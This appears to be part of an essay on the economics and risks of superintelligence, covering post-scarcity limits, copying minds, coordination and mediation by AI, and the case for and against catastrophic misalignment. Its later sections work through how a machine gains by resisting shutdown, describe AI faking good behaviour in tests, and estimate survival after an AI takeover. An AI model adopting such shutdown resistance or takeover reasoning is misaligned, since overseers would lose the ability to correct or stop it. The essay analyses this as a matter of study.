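Time is harder to expand. Medicine might lengthen people's lives, but each day would still have 24 hours. Even someone with a thousand robot servants would need two hours to watch a two-hour film. Attention from other people is scarce because an hour of being listened to by a friend takes an hour of the friend's time. For everyone to get three hours a day of another person's undivided attention, people would have to give three hours a day on average. AI companions could relieve this shortage for people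 who are happy to talk to a machine, but not for those who want a human listener.

Extra wealth may do little more than raise the price of positional goods. If a thousand households want one of the ten houses on a lake, and every household becomes ten times richer, 990 of them will still live elsewhere. The price of a lake house may rise tenfold, because the richest households can all bid ten times as much. Growth can even make this competition more important, since people who have enough food and clothing have more left to spend on outbidding one another.

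People can reduce the competition by competing over different things. One person may want to be the best chess player in town and another to have the finest roses. A society with more leisure could support more such contests, so more people would win something, even though each contest still has only one winner. This helps much more with competition for prestige than with competition for lake houses.

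### When minds can be copied

Economic growth makes people richer only if it outpaces population growth. World population is growing at about 1 per cent a year, and the rate is falling. If the economy doubled every five years, it would grow 16-fold in 20 years while the population grew by about a fifth, so the average person would become about 13 times richer.

Bostrom points out that this comfortable result depends on how slowly humans reproduce. A couple can have about one child a year, and the child needs well over a decade to grow up. Uploads and AI systems that copied themselves would reverse the result, even at a far slower rate than the doubling every few days that he considers possible. Suppose the economy doubles every five years while the minds double every year:

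growth of the economy in 20 years = 2^4 = 16

growth in the number of minds = 2^20 = 1,048,576

change in income per mind = 16 / 1,048,576 = 1/65,536

A mind that started with an income of 65,536 dollars a year would end up with one dollar. In practice the copying would slow long before that, because each mind has to pay for electricity and hardware. If running a mind cost 1,000 dollars a year, the average income would fall that far in about seven and a half years, and from then on the number of minds could grow no faster than the economy. Most would live at subsistence level in a very rich world. The economist Thomas Malthus described this trap for human populations.

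A guaranteed minimum income scheme would soon go bankrupt if minds could keep copying themselves freely. Settling space would not prevent scarcity for long either. Even if people expanded in every direction at the speed of light, the volume they had reached would grow by only about 3 per cent from year 100 to year 101, while a population that doubled every year would grow by 100 per cent.

The extra minds could also speed up the economy by working. If the economy doubled every year as well, income per mind would stay level. The automated factories in MacAskill and Moorhouse's example grow more slowly than that, although they think industry might double every few months at its peak. But industry on Earth could keep up this pace for only about 13 doublings of energy use, unless it also became more energy-efficient. Copying minds could continue for as long as there was hardware to run them on.

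How much the argument matters depends on whose welfare counts. If AI systems are tools without interests of their own, copies count as machines, and their owners will stop making them when another would no longer be profitable. Income per person would then mean income per human, which copying could raise. If the copies are uploaded people, or AI systems whose welfare matters, their poverty would mean that scarcity had not ended. A society could also choose to limit copying.

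### Which kind of post-scarcity survives

Strong post-scarcity, in which nothing is scarce, isn't possible even with perfect machines, because some goods, such as houses on a particular lake, would still be limited. Weak post-scarcity, in which people can meet most of their material wants with little work, looks possible, and it doesn't require a singularity.

Suppose that all costs are ultimately labour, and that people are content with the fixed bundle of goods they have now and take the gains from automation as free time. If machines take over 80 per cent of the work, a 40-hour week becomes 8 hours with no loss of goods. At 95 per cent it becomes two hours, and at 99 per cent 24 minutes. For Keynes's 15-hour week, machines would need to do only 62.5 per cent of the work. At 80 per cent, people who wanted twice as much could have it for 16 hours a week. The remaining work would be hard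 to share out, because it might all need nurses or plumbers, who could end up working full weeks while everyone else had nothing to do.

Poor countries need more goods as well as more leisure, so the ceiling on output matters more for them. A fivefold rise would be a huge improvement for a family living on a few dollars a day but wouldn't make it rich by wealthy countries' standards. Weak post-scarcity for everyone therefore requires that machines can do much more than 80 per cent of the work, that people readily switch to whatever becomes cheap, or that much of the output goes to the poorest people. It also requires that the number of minds with a claim on the output doesn't grow faster than the output does.

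### What productivity figures can reveal

The productivity effects of AI in 2026 are a poor test of these models, because their early predictions barely differ. The table shows the effect, at three elasticities, of AI halving the cost of tasks that make up 5 per cent of spending. It also shows the eventual ceiling if 80 per cent of tasks later become free.

| Elasticity | Immediate rise in output | Share of spending on the cheaper tasks afterwards | Eventual ceiling |
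|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6% | 2.6% | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 3.0% | 3.6% | 25 times |
| 1 | 3.5% | 5.0% | none |

A gain of about 3 per cent fits all three models, and if it arrived over several years, statisticians would struggle to separate it from the economy's ordinary ups and downs. Official statistics may also understate the gain at first, because they miss much of the heavy investment firms make in reorganising themselves around a major new technology. Measured productivity can therefore be lower than expected for years before it rises. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* cites Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, who describe this pattern as a "productivity J-curve". Neither a small gain today nor a large gain in one kind of work, such as programming, is strong evidence about whether rapid growth will follow.

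GDP can understate the gains even after they arrive. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to American farming, which was one of the country's largest employers in 1900 but became so productive that it now makes up less than 1 per cent of GDP. This is an example of Baumol's cost disease, in which sectors that improve slowly take up a growing share of the economy. If AI made most goods nearly free, GDP might come to consist mainly of rents, care work and other things that were still expensive, and it could grow modestly while factories multiplied.

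Shares of spending are a better early test than total output. In the table, they range from 2.6 to 5.0 per cent, almost a twofold difference. If translation and programming become much cheaper and total spending on them soon falls, customers are probably slow to substitute them for other things, and the remaining expensive tasks will hold back growth. If customers buy enough more that total spending holds steady or rises, the ceiling on growth is much higher or absent, and by Song's formula land rents should stay level or fall.

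## Whether it could solve global coordination problems

Cheap production wouldn't stop two countries from using the extra output to build weapons aimed at each other. Both might prefer to spend it on hospitals, yet each might be right to fear cutting back first. This is a coordination problem, in which parties acting in their own interest end up with a result they all like less than one they could reach together. Overfishing and climate change have the same structure. Whether a superintelligence could help depends on why the parties fail to cooperate, and often the reason isn't a lack of intelligence.

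### Why rational countries race

Suppose two countries, A and B, each decide whether to restrain a weapons programme or race ahead with it. The table shows each country's score, with A's first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is better by 1 either way, and B faces the same choice, so neither makes a mistake by racing. But when both race, each gets 1, and each would have got 3 if both had restrained.

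Racing stops paying only if the expected penalty is more than 1:

chance of detection × fine > 1

If inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine must exceed 2. If they catch a tenth, it must exceed 10.

The prospect of losing future cooperation can deter cheating without a fine. Suppose each of two countries holds back until the other races, and then races for good. A country that cheats gains 1 this year and loses 2 in every later year, so holding back is the better choice if the chance of the game continuing each year is at least one in three. If cheating goes unnoticed for an extra year, that chance has to be at least 58 per cent.

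A superintelligence might provide information about the true scores, find better terms through bargaining, make cheating easier to detect, or punish those that cheat. In this game, information and bargaining aren't enough by themselves, because both countries already know the scores and either can break a promise of restraint without penalty.

### Better information

Information helps when the parties are wrong about the scores. Suppose a country that races alone would really score 2, not the 4 it expects, because the weapon would also endanger its owner. Each country would then do better to restrain if its rival were more than 50 per cent likely to do the same, and to race if the odds were lower. A forecast that both sides trusted might then be enough to end the race.

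People are often bad at foreseeing such effects. *How Could Future AI Help Tackle Global Complex Problems?* (Grisogono, 2020) reviews experiments in which volunteers managed complicated simulated worlds. Most had some early successes, but then the side effects of their decisions caused problems, and about 90 per cent ended in lasting failure or catastrophe. The successful minority tolerated uncertainty and kept testing their own ideas. Audiences easily recognise which habits lead to success, yet 90 per cent of the same people fall into bad habits when they take charge. Grisogono wants AI that helps people avoid these habits and keep track of more causes at once. But these experiments involved one person managing a difficult system, and rivals may keep racing each other even if they understand the system perfectly.

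If all governments consulted similar AIs, they might also all make the same mistake. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated financial markets with AI traders and found that more capable models behaved more alike. This similarity reduced risk when their shared reasoning was right but was harmful when they shared misinformation.

### Could a computer replace prices?

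Economists have debated for a century whether a central authority could coordinate a whole economy. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that socialist planners could not do it rationally. If the state owns all the machines and raw materials, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. Without prices, planners can't tell whether a bridge should use steel or concrete, because they can't compare the value of each material's other uses.

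Friedrich Hayek shifted the argument to knowledge. A shopkeeper knows which customers will wait for a delivery, and a foreman knows which machine is about to fail. In a 1945 essay, Hayek argued that no planner could collect all these scattered facts, but that prices let people act on them anyway. If a copper mine floods, the price rises, and thousands of firms that have never heard of the mine use less copper.

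Critics of planning in the 1930s also doubted that anyone could solve the enormous number of equations a plan would require. More computing power is a good answer to that objection. Given a list of resources, production methods and goals, a computer can search for the best plan. The solution includes figures much like prices, which show how much more the economy could achieve with one extra unit of each scarce input. Planners could use these figures to choose between steel and concrete, which partly answers Mises's objection as well.

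The computer still needs accurate information. Suppose a planner divides 100 tonnes of steel between two factories in proportion to what they ask for. One needs 40 tonnes and the other 60. If the first asks for 80 and the second asks for the 60 it needs, the first gets 57 tonnes and the second 43. A faster computer given the same requests would divide the steel just as badly. In a market, the first factory would have to pay for the extra 17 tonnes, which gives it a reason not to exaggerate.

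A superintelligence could reduce the problem with sensors in every factory and a good model of when managers lie. It would have more trouble with knowledge that doesn't exist yet, such as whether people will like a product nobody has tried. The economy might also get harder to predict as firms used AI to outwit the planner. Calculation also can't settle whose wants the plan should serve. The planner could let people trade and experiment to reveal what they know and want, but it would then be relying on the kind of market Hayek defended.

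### Bargaining through AI agents

Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, sides with Hayek. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), he proposes giving everyone a personal AI agent that knows their preferences and bargains for them. The idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately if bargaining took little effort. In practice, bargaining has high transaction costs, which are the effort of finding the people affected, agreeing on terms and enforcing them.

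In one of Krier's examples, a family whose child has asthma dislikes diesel fumes. Their agent quotes delivery trucks a fee to use the street, and each truck's agent either pays it or picks another route. If a woman in labour is going to hospital, everyone's agents waive the fee. Ten thousand residents could also instantly form a coalition and name a price for accepting a factory's emissions, which would be far too much work for them today.

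Easier bargaining doesn't make people honest, though. Krier imagines homeowners who each privately enter the lowest payment they would accept from a developer. Software combines these into one offer that pays everyone the same price. He thinks overstating your minimum would then only risk losing the deal. But suppose the developer needs all ten owners to agree and would pay up to 400,000 dollars in total. Nine would accept 10,000 each and the tenth wants 30,000, so the common price is 30,000. If the tenth claims 40,000 instead, the deal still goes through and everyone gets 10,000 more. If the tenth guesses wrong and claims 45,000, a worthwhile deal fails.

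Krier would discourage owners from holding out by taxing them on the price they claim. At 2 per cent a year, an owner who overstates the price by 10,000 dollars pays only 200 dollars more a year, so the tax would have to be much higher to deter a one-off gamble. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that the difficulty is general. If a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation private, and it is uncertain whether a trade is worthwhile, no voluntary scheme without an outside subsidy can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens. Faster agents don't change this unless they can also reveal the other side's valuation.

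Some friction is useful, too. A reader commenting on Krier's essay pointed out that AI now lets applicants send tailored CVs in bulk, so a tailored CV no longer shows real interest in the job. The agents' loyalty also matters. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on AI agents in digital markets, predicts that the results will depend partly on whether agents work within one platform or across several.

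Krier accepts that before anyone can bargain, somebody has to decide whether a factory starts with a right to pollute or its neighbours with a right to clean air. A poor farmer may also sell such a right cheaply just because he needs cash. Krier leaves the initial assignment of rights to existing law and democratic politics, and he expects the state to enforce the agents' contracts. This makes his proposal much more plausible for a neighbourhood than for the world, since no court can enforce a contract against a superpower. Krier says only that such agents might "perhaps one day" help with disputes between states.

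### AI as a mediator

The agents in Krier's scheme trade on behalf of people who already know what they want, whereas a mediator tries to help people find common ground while their views are still changing. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine mediates on political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion. One language model drafts perhaps 32 statements that might express the group's shared view, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system treats these predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winning statement. The members then criticise the statement, and the system redrafts it.

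In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator with 5,734 people. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators in 56 per cent of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. The lead was modest, but the AI took seconds rather than the minutes people needed. Disagreement fell in groups with the AI mediator but not in groups that talked without a mediator. The researchers got similar results in a citizens' assembly chosen to reflect the British population.

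Later work looks at how to scale up the method. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, note that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' success. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so their attention limits how far mediation can grow. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that aiming for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together.

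These experiments are encouraging about ordinary political disagreement, but participants gave up nothing by endorsing a statement. Two governments could endorse an excellent statement in favour of restraint, and each would still gain 1 by racing.

Rivals would also want to know who built the mediator. A government that controlled it could count the rankings honestly and still get its way if all 32 drafts favoured its position. Tessler and colleagues suggest building fairness into every part of the system and continually checking what the models are doing. Rivals could go further if each side supplied half of the drafts and predicted only its own side's rankings. That would stop one side from slanting all the drafts, but rivals might still fear that a mediator much cleverer than its inspectors had aims they couldn't detect. A less capable mediator that both sides could understand might therefore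 be more useful to them.

### Conflicts over rank and values

Some rivals want to be ahead more than they want to do well. Suppose each country subtracts a share w of its rival's score from its own. The table then gives:

gain from racing = 1 + 3w

gain to each if both restrain instead of race = 2 × (1 − w)

At w = 0.5, the temptation to race rises from 1 to 2.5, and the benefit of an agreement falls from 2 to 1. With half of violations detected, the fine must now exceed 5 to deter violations. At w = 1, only the lead matters, so no agreement on restraint can leave both better off, and even a superintelligence couldn't find one that does.

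Most rivals care about more than one thing, so a mediator can look for trades. Suppose two countries dispute a river and a fishing ground. One values the river at 8 and the fishing ground at 2, and the other has the opposite values. Splitting both equally gives each country 5, but giving each country the one it values more gives each 8. Human diplomats already make such trades, and a machine could search for them across hundreds of issues.

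A dispute is harder to resolve when both sides claim the same holy city and consider any offer of money an insult. Better information may make things worse by showing each side how little the other will ever concede. A mediator might still help them live with the disagreement, for example through shared access or a promise to leave the question for another generation, but only if both sides will accept less than victory.

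### Catching cheats

Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, imagines AI agents that can "cheaply mobilise, negotiate, and verify" for people. Easier verification would help the two countries. Suppose one of them could hide a banned laboratory at any of 100 sites, and inspectors have time to visit 50. They would find it half the time, so the fine must exceed 2. If an AI could rule out 40 sites from satellite images and electricity records, the inspectors would find the laboratory 83 per cent of the time, and a fine of just over 1.2 would be enough.

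False alarms matter as much as missed violations. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest country with probability f, and catch a cheat with probability p, the condition becomes:

(p − f) × fine > 1

With p at 0.5 and f at 0.1, the fine must exceed 2.5, and an honest country loses about 0.25 a round to false accusations. If f rises to 0.4 and p stays the same, the fine must exceed 10, and an honest country loses more than 4 a round on average. That is more than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint, so it would do better to refuse the agreement.

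A superintelligence could probably reduce both kinds of error, but the cheater might also have one and use it to hide. Software is also easier to hide than a missile silo, because a copy of an AI model fits on ordinary storage devices. Countries may refuse inspections for fear of exposing military secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs are a partial solution, because they let someone prove a claim about data without revealing the data. Krier suggests using them to keep people's preferences private. A country could use one to prove that the computers it has declared did no banned work, but not that it has no undeclared computers.

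### Making agreements hold

Sometimes the parties can cooperate without fines by giving up control. Suppose each country can hand its weapons programme to a mediator that follows a published rule. If both do, the mediator restrains both programmes. If only one does, the mediator races on that country's behalf. A country that hands over control gets 3 if its rival does the same and 1 if its rival races. A country that races itself gets 1 in both cases. Handing over control is therefore never worse than racing.

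In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this and other arrangements with six language models in four games, one of which closely resembles the race above. They told each model to maximise its own points. The models proposed their own mediators and contracts and voted on which to use. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved on average.

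| What the researchers added | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Changing partners, with long records of past behaviour | 23% |
| Changing partners, with simpler records | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator | 70% |
| Binding contracts with payments | 80% |

When the researchers simulated a population in which the higher-scoring models became more common, repeated play, mediation and contracts all came close to the full gain. Selfish agents can therefore cooperate very well under the right rules. But Tewolde and colleagues also prove that universal defection remains stable under all of these arrangements, so the rules don't guarantee cooperation. In the two most successful arrangements, the experimenters also made sure that the mediator followed its plan and that everyone paid what they owed.

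Countries have nobody in the experimenters' position. A singleton, the single world power that Bostrom describes, would be the extreme solution. Bostrom lists arms races among the problems it could solve, and notes that they are costly even without a war. But a singleton that can fine any country for breaking a treaty can also fine countries that elect presidents it opposes.

One reply is to give the enforcer as little power as possible. Each country could deposit something worth 3 points with a neutral body that can only return the deposit or give it to the other side. If half of violations are detected, a country that cheats loses 1.5 points on average, which is enough to stop the race without an army. The arrangement fails if a country can seize its deposit back. Krier raises a similar problem inside countries, where a ruler can break any promise because nobody has authority over the ruler.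 He hopes that public records and automated audits would make breaking promises politically damaging. They probably would where courts and elections already work, but less so where the ruler controls the auditors.

### AI agents that share a fishery

Groups sometimes manage without an outside enforcer by making and policing their own rules. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI agents could do this. In one of its three scenarios, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tonnes. Catches of 10 tonnes each are sustainable, but if each agent tries to take 12, the lake is empty in the third month.

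The best of the 15 models tested, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 53 per cent of runs. With a selfish newcomer in the group, that fell to 33 per cent. Agents that couldn't talk to each other overused the resource by 22 per cent more. Survival lengthened by four months on average when one added sentence told the agents how much each could take before stocks would fall if everyone did the same. Many of the failures therefore happened because the agents didn't work out the consequences of their actions, and a superintelligence should be good at predicting them.

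Greater intelligence can also make cooperation worse. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven agents 20 tokens each a round to keep or put into a common pool. The pool grew by 60 per cent, and its members shared it equally. With all seven in one pool, a contributed token returned only about 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed little or nothing 69 per cent of the time, whereas none of the four traditional models did so. A clever agent could see that it would gain by free-riding, whereas in the fishery overfishing soon hurt everyone, so agents that thought ahead had a reason to stop. Without special arrangements, the newer models in Tewolde and colleagues' study defected whether or not they used extended reasoning.

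*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) reports that the effect of more sophisticated agents depends on the amount of the resource available per agent. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites work in which capable models failed to coordinate even when they had nothing to lose by coordinating. All the agents in Piatti and colleagues' simulation had equal rights to the resource, as *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) notes, but countries rarely have equal rights to the resources they share.

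Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let agents in a similar fishery write binding laws and vote on them. With plenty of fish, groups that could make laws reached the end without anyone starving in 30 of 40 runs, compared with 21 of 40 for groups that couldn't. That difference could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons. In the harshest version, the sustainable catch fell to 28 units a round while five agents needed 35, so the lake could feed only four. Groups that could make laws then succeeded in 1 of 40 runs, and groups that couldn't never succeeded.

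The agents often proposed expelling someone but voted the proposals down. Letting one agent pass laws alone raised the number of successes to 6 of 40. Giving the group a reserve of 100 units raised the number to 11, and ten of those groups kept all five members. The reserve could cover a shortfall of 7 units a round for 14 rounds, longer than the game lasted. Extended reasoning also produced 11 successes, but all of them involved removing members.

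How the choice was presented also had a large effect. When Rehm replayed votes on one expulsion law, it passed 8 per cent of the time if the ballot named the victim and 55 per cent if the removal would happen later. This is a reason not to infer much about a superintelligence's character from such experiments. The results with the reserve are more useful. Agreements that divide a surplus are easier to reach than agreements about who must lose, so if AI did bring abundance, that might ease many conflicts over goods without AI having to mediate them.

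### New races that AI creates

AI could also make coordination harder by giving dangerous abilities to more people. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that the basic issue is how much power a superintelligence confers on its user or itself. An obedient system could do enormous damage for a doomsday cult. If 1,000 groups could each cause a catastrophe, and each had a 99.9 per cent chance of refraining, the chance that all of them would refrain is about 37 per cent. Bargaining can't help with a group that wants only destruction. Krier agrees, and leaves such threats to the state.

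The race to build superintelligence may be the hardest to stop. Suppose that winning it alone is worth 50 points instead of 4. If half of violations are detected, the fine must then exceed 94 points to deter them. Without a fine, the competitors will hold back only if the game has at least a 96 per cent chance of continuing each year. If the winner could stop everyone else from catching up, there would be no later rounds in which to punish it, and probably nobody could collect the fine.

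A superintelligence might be able to police the race to build one, but it wouldn't exist until somebody had won. Rivals would have to reach an agreement before then, through talks like those governments and AI companies have begun, and inspectors would have to rely on weaker AI. That might be an advantage, since rivals could more easily check a weaker system and trust its results.

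## Whether it would serve human ends

A country that won the race to build superintelligence would benefit only if the system then did what the country wanted. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, expect that it wouldn't, and that the winner would die along with everyone else. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is the fullest recent statement of the sceptical case. *IABIED Book Review* quotes its central claim, that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". The argument has four main premises:

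1. Intelligence does not fix goals, so a superintelligence could have almost any goal.
2. Almost any long-term goal gives a system reasons to gather resources, stay in operation and keep its goal unchanged.
3. Training does not reliably install the goal that developers intend.
4. A superintelligence would be able to take what it wanted.

If all four premises are true, a superintelligence would probably pursue a goal nobody chose, and would use up land, energy and materials that people need to live. If each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is about 41 per cent. For that chance to reach 95 per cent, each premise would need a chance of nearly 99 per cent.

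### Intelligence without morality

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, and a search for the best plan can serve any purpose. A superintelligence might count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or calculate digits of pi forever. He adds that goals like these would be easier to build into a machine than human values, which are far more complicated.

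The Kantian tradition suggests that a very intelligent machine would discover what is right and act on it. Bostrom answers with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an imaginary man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner. Similarly, a machine might lack whatever makes people respond to moral truths and still be very good at achieving its goals.

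Moral insight would protect people only if moral truths existed, a machine good at planning found them, and finding them changed what it did. The truths would also have to favour people. For example, a machine convinced that it ought to create as much happiness as possible might replace humans with beings that could be happier while using less energy.

In his orthogonality thesis, Bostrom claims only that these combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. A superintelligence could aim to count sand or could care about people, depending on how developers build it.

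### Why different goals lead to similar behaviour

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that an AI with harmless goals could still do harm. He expected any sufficiently advanced AI to have "drives" to improve itself, protect its goals from change, protect itself from harm and acquire resources, unless its designers deliberately counteracted them. Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge. He points out that people fill in tax returns without any urge to do so, because it keeps them out of trouble that would interfere with most other things they want. He calls the general claim instrumental convergence.

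Suppose a machine counts 100 million grains of sand a year, and at the end of each year there is a 10 per cent chance that its owners switch it off for good. On average it will count a billion grains:

expected total = grains per year / yearly chance of shutdown

If it spent 5 per cent of its time making itself harder to switch off, and this halved the chance of being switched off, it would count 95 million grains a year and 1.9 billion in all. It would do better by resisting even if it had no fear of death. But if the job ended after one year, the same precautions would gain it nothing and it would count 5 million fewer grains, so the incentive to resist comes from goals that extend well into the future.

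The machine also has a reason to protect its goal, because it would count less sand if its owners made it care about something else. Bostrom lists some exceptions. A system might change its goals to win trust, for example by adopting a commitment to keep its promises and letting others verify that commitment. It might also drop a goal that took up a lot of memory and rarely affected its decisions.

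### What training leaves open

Developers adjust a modern AI until it behaves well in training, rather than writing down its goals line by line, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour. In the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. The table lists three of the motives it might end up with and adds a guess at where each could lead.

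| What the AI ends up valuing | What it does in training | What it might do with far more power |
|---|---|---|
| Red barns | Paints the barn red | Covers the country with red barns |
| Approving looks from the owner | Paints the barn red | Gives the owner a drug that makes him smile |
| Bright colours | Paints the barn red | Repaints everything, including the owner |

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but gave few of them any interest in sperm banks. They ran an online poll in which a "shady superbeing" offers, for one dollar, to put one of your chromosomes into each of a million children born next year. People have 46 chromosomes, so in genetic terms this is like having about 21,739 children. Almost half of the roughly 1,500 respondents turned the offer down. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against taking the poll too seriously,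 since some respondents may have distrusted the superbeing.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks animal breeding is a better comparison for AI development than natural selection, because developers can deliberately shape what they get. If breeders selected people for friendliness, and the smartest of the friendly ones ran the programme carefully, he thinks it might keep working until people's abilities were very far beyond today's. This is more encouraging about the next few generations of AI than about a superintelligence, whose abilities might be beyond the point where he expects the method to fail.

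Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* gives another reason to doubt the comparison with evolution. Natural selection couldn't aim people directly at genetic fitness, because until recently nobody had the concept. Language models, by contrast, learn early what "helpful" and "honest" mean from a vast amount of human writing. A system can understand honesty without being honest, but Carlsmith thinks that having the concept so early makes it more likely to shape the system's motives.

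### Machines that accept correction

Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote his essay shortly before joining Anthropic, accepts much of the sceptical case. He agrees that if a superintelligence pursued slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as it could, the result would be roughly worthless to people. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the extreme example of an AI that shares every human value except the liking for novelty, and so might repeat the same "best" day for ever.

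Carlsmith answers that developers don't need to build a machine with long-term goals of its own. They could aim for one that follows instructions safely and rejects any chance to seize power, much as an honest accountant doesn't steal even when the money would go to a good cause. Researchers often call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. A corrigible sand counter would let people switch it off even though resisting would gain it 900 million grains.

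This approach leaves more room for error. Image-recognition software is reliable enough for many uses even though it misidentifies some altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person. An AI's motives could likewise be quite strange, as long as it refused every dangerous option it actually met.

Carlsmith admits several weaknesses. An AI with even a few long-term goals might find a harmful plan that its scruples didn't quite rule out. It might fake good behaviour during testing. Its refusals would also have to hold the first time it had a real chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic. They think a willingness to accept changes interferes with a system's ability to pursue its goals, and would get harder to maintain as the system became more capable.

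Testing and correction may work better on AI of intermediate ability. Carlsmith wants such systems to do much of the research on making their successors safe. This plan depends on whether people can check the results. If an AI proposes a way of detecting lies, researchers can try it on models they have trained to lie. But an AI with hidden goals could leave a flaw in the method that only a more capable model would exploit, and tests on current models might not find it. Carlsmith is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that the approach would work, but he shares their alarm at having to try it.

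### The price of Earth's sunlight

Suppose correction fails and a superintelligence with its own goals takes over. People might still survive if leaving them alone cost it very little. Earth blocks a disc of sunlight, while the Sun shines in all directions, so the planet's share of the light is:

share = R² / (4 × d²)

Earth has a radius of about 6.4 million metres and orbits about 150 billion metres from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or one part in 2.2 billion. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose less than a billionth of the energy.

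Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, replies that a superintelligence wouldn't leave Earth its sunlight just because that would take little of the Sun's output. Earth's share of that output is about the same as 77 dollars out of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's 170 billion, and Arnault won't give you 77 dollars just because he can afford it. A superintelligence that did want people to live would need only a small part of the Sun's output to keep them alive. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone, which is roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, although growing food would take much more.

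Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, but this doesn't guarantee that people could pay a superintelligence for their sunlight. In Yudkowsky's example, each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, the more productive country needs 26 hours of work and the other needs 50. If the first makes more buns and swaps some for hot dogs, they need only 25 and 45. The calculation assumes that both countries survive and keep their land. A superintelligence could instead take the land, and would gain by doing so if it could make more with Earth's sunlight than people would offer in exchange. Horses could still pull carts after cars replaced them, but their work was often worth less than the hay they ate.

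Yudkowsky's argument assumes that at least one superintelligence would have a use for nearly all the sunlight. He expects this because an AI that did a little work and then stopped would be less profitable, so companies would replace it with a more persistent one. Even a lazy AI might build a hard-working one to save itself effort. The argument also assumes that the superintelligence would not care about people, or not in a way that helps them. His critics mostly dispute this second assumption.

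### Would slight concern be enough?

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) quotes Christiano as putting the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent. But he thinks near-certainty of this is unjustified. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, and he estimates that they would give much more than a millionth of their resources to protecting what weaker creatures want. Someone who expects an AI to give less than a trillionth therefore expects it to be at least a million times less kind than humans. Training might also produce some kindness, since AI learns from human writing and developers reward it for treating people well.

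A single example is weak evidence, and humans also kill billions of animals a year for food. Slight concern may protect the weak only when there is almost nothing to gain by harming them.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates what misaligned AIs that had already taken over would give up by keeping people alive as industry expanded across Earth and into space. He thinks it would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and that the AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Storing people as uploads might use a trillionth.

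Greenblatt gives an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and an 80 per cent chance that a slight motive would be enough. Multiplying these gives about 70 per cent. A reader who commented on his notes put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, though neither of them has data that could settle the matter. Using the midpoint of the reader's range, 12.5 per cent, in the same calculation gives 10 per cent.

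Slight concern could fail to protect people if the AIs were impatient. An AI that valued everything 5 per cent less for each year it had to wait would lose about 0.4 per cent of the total from a month's delay, or about four million times a billionth of the total. Competition might also prevent AIs from accepting the delay, or an AI might never get round to acting on such a minor wish.

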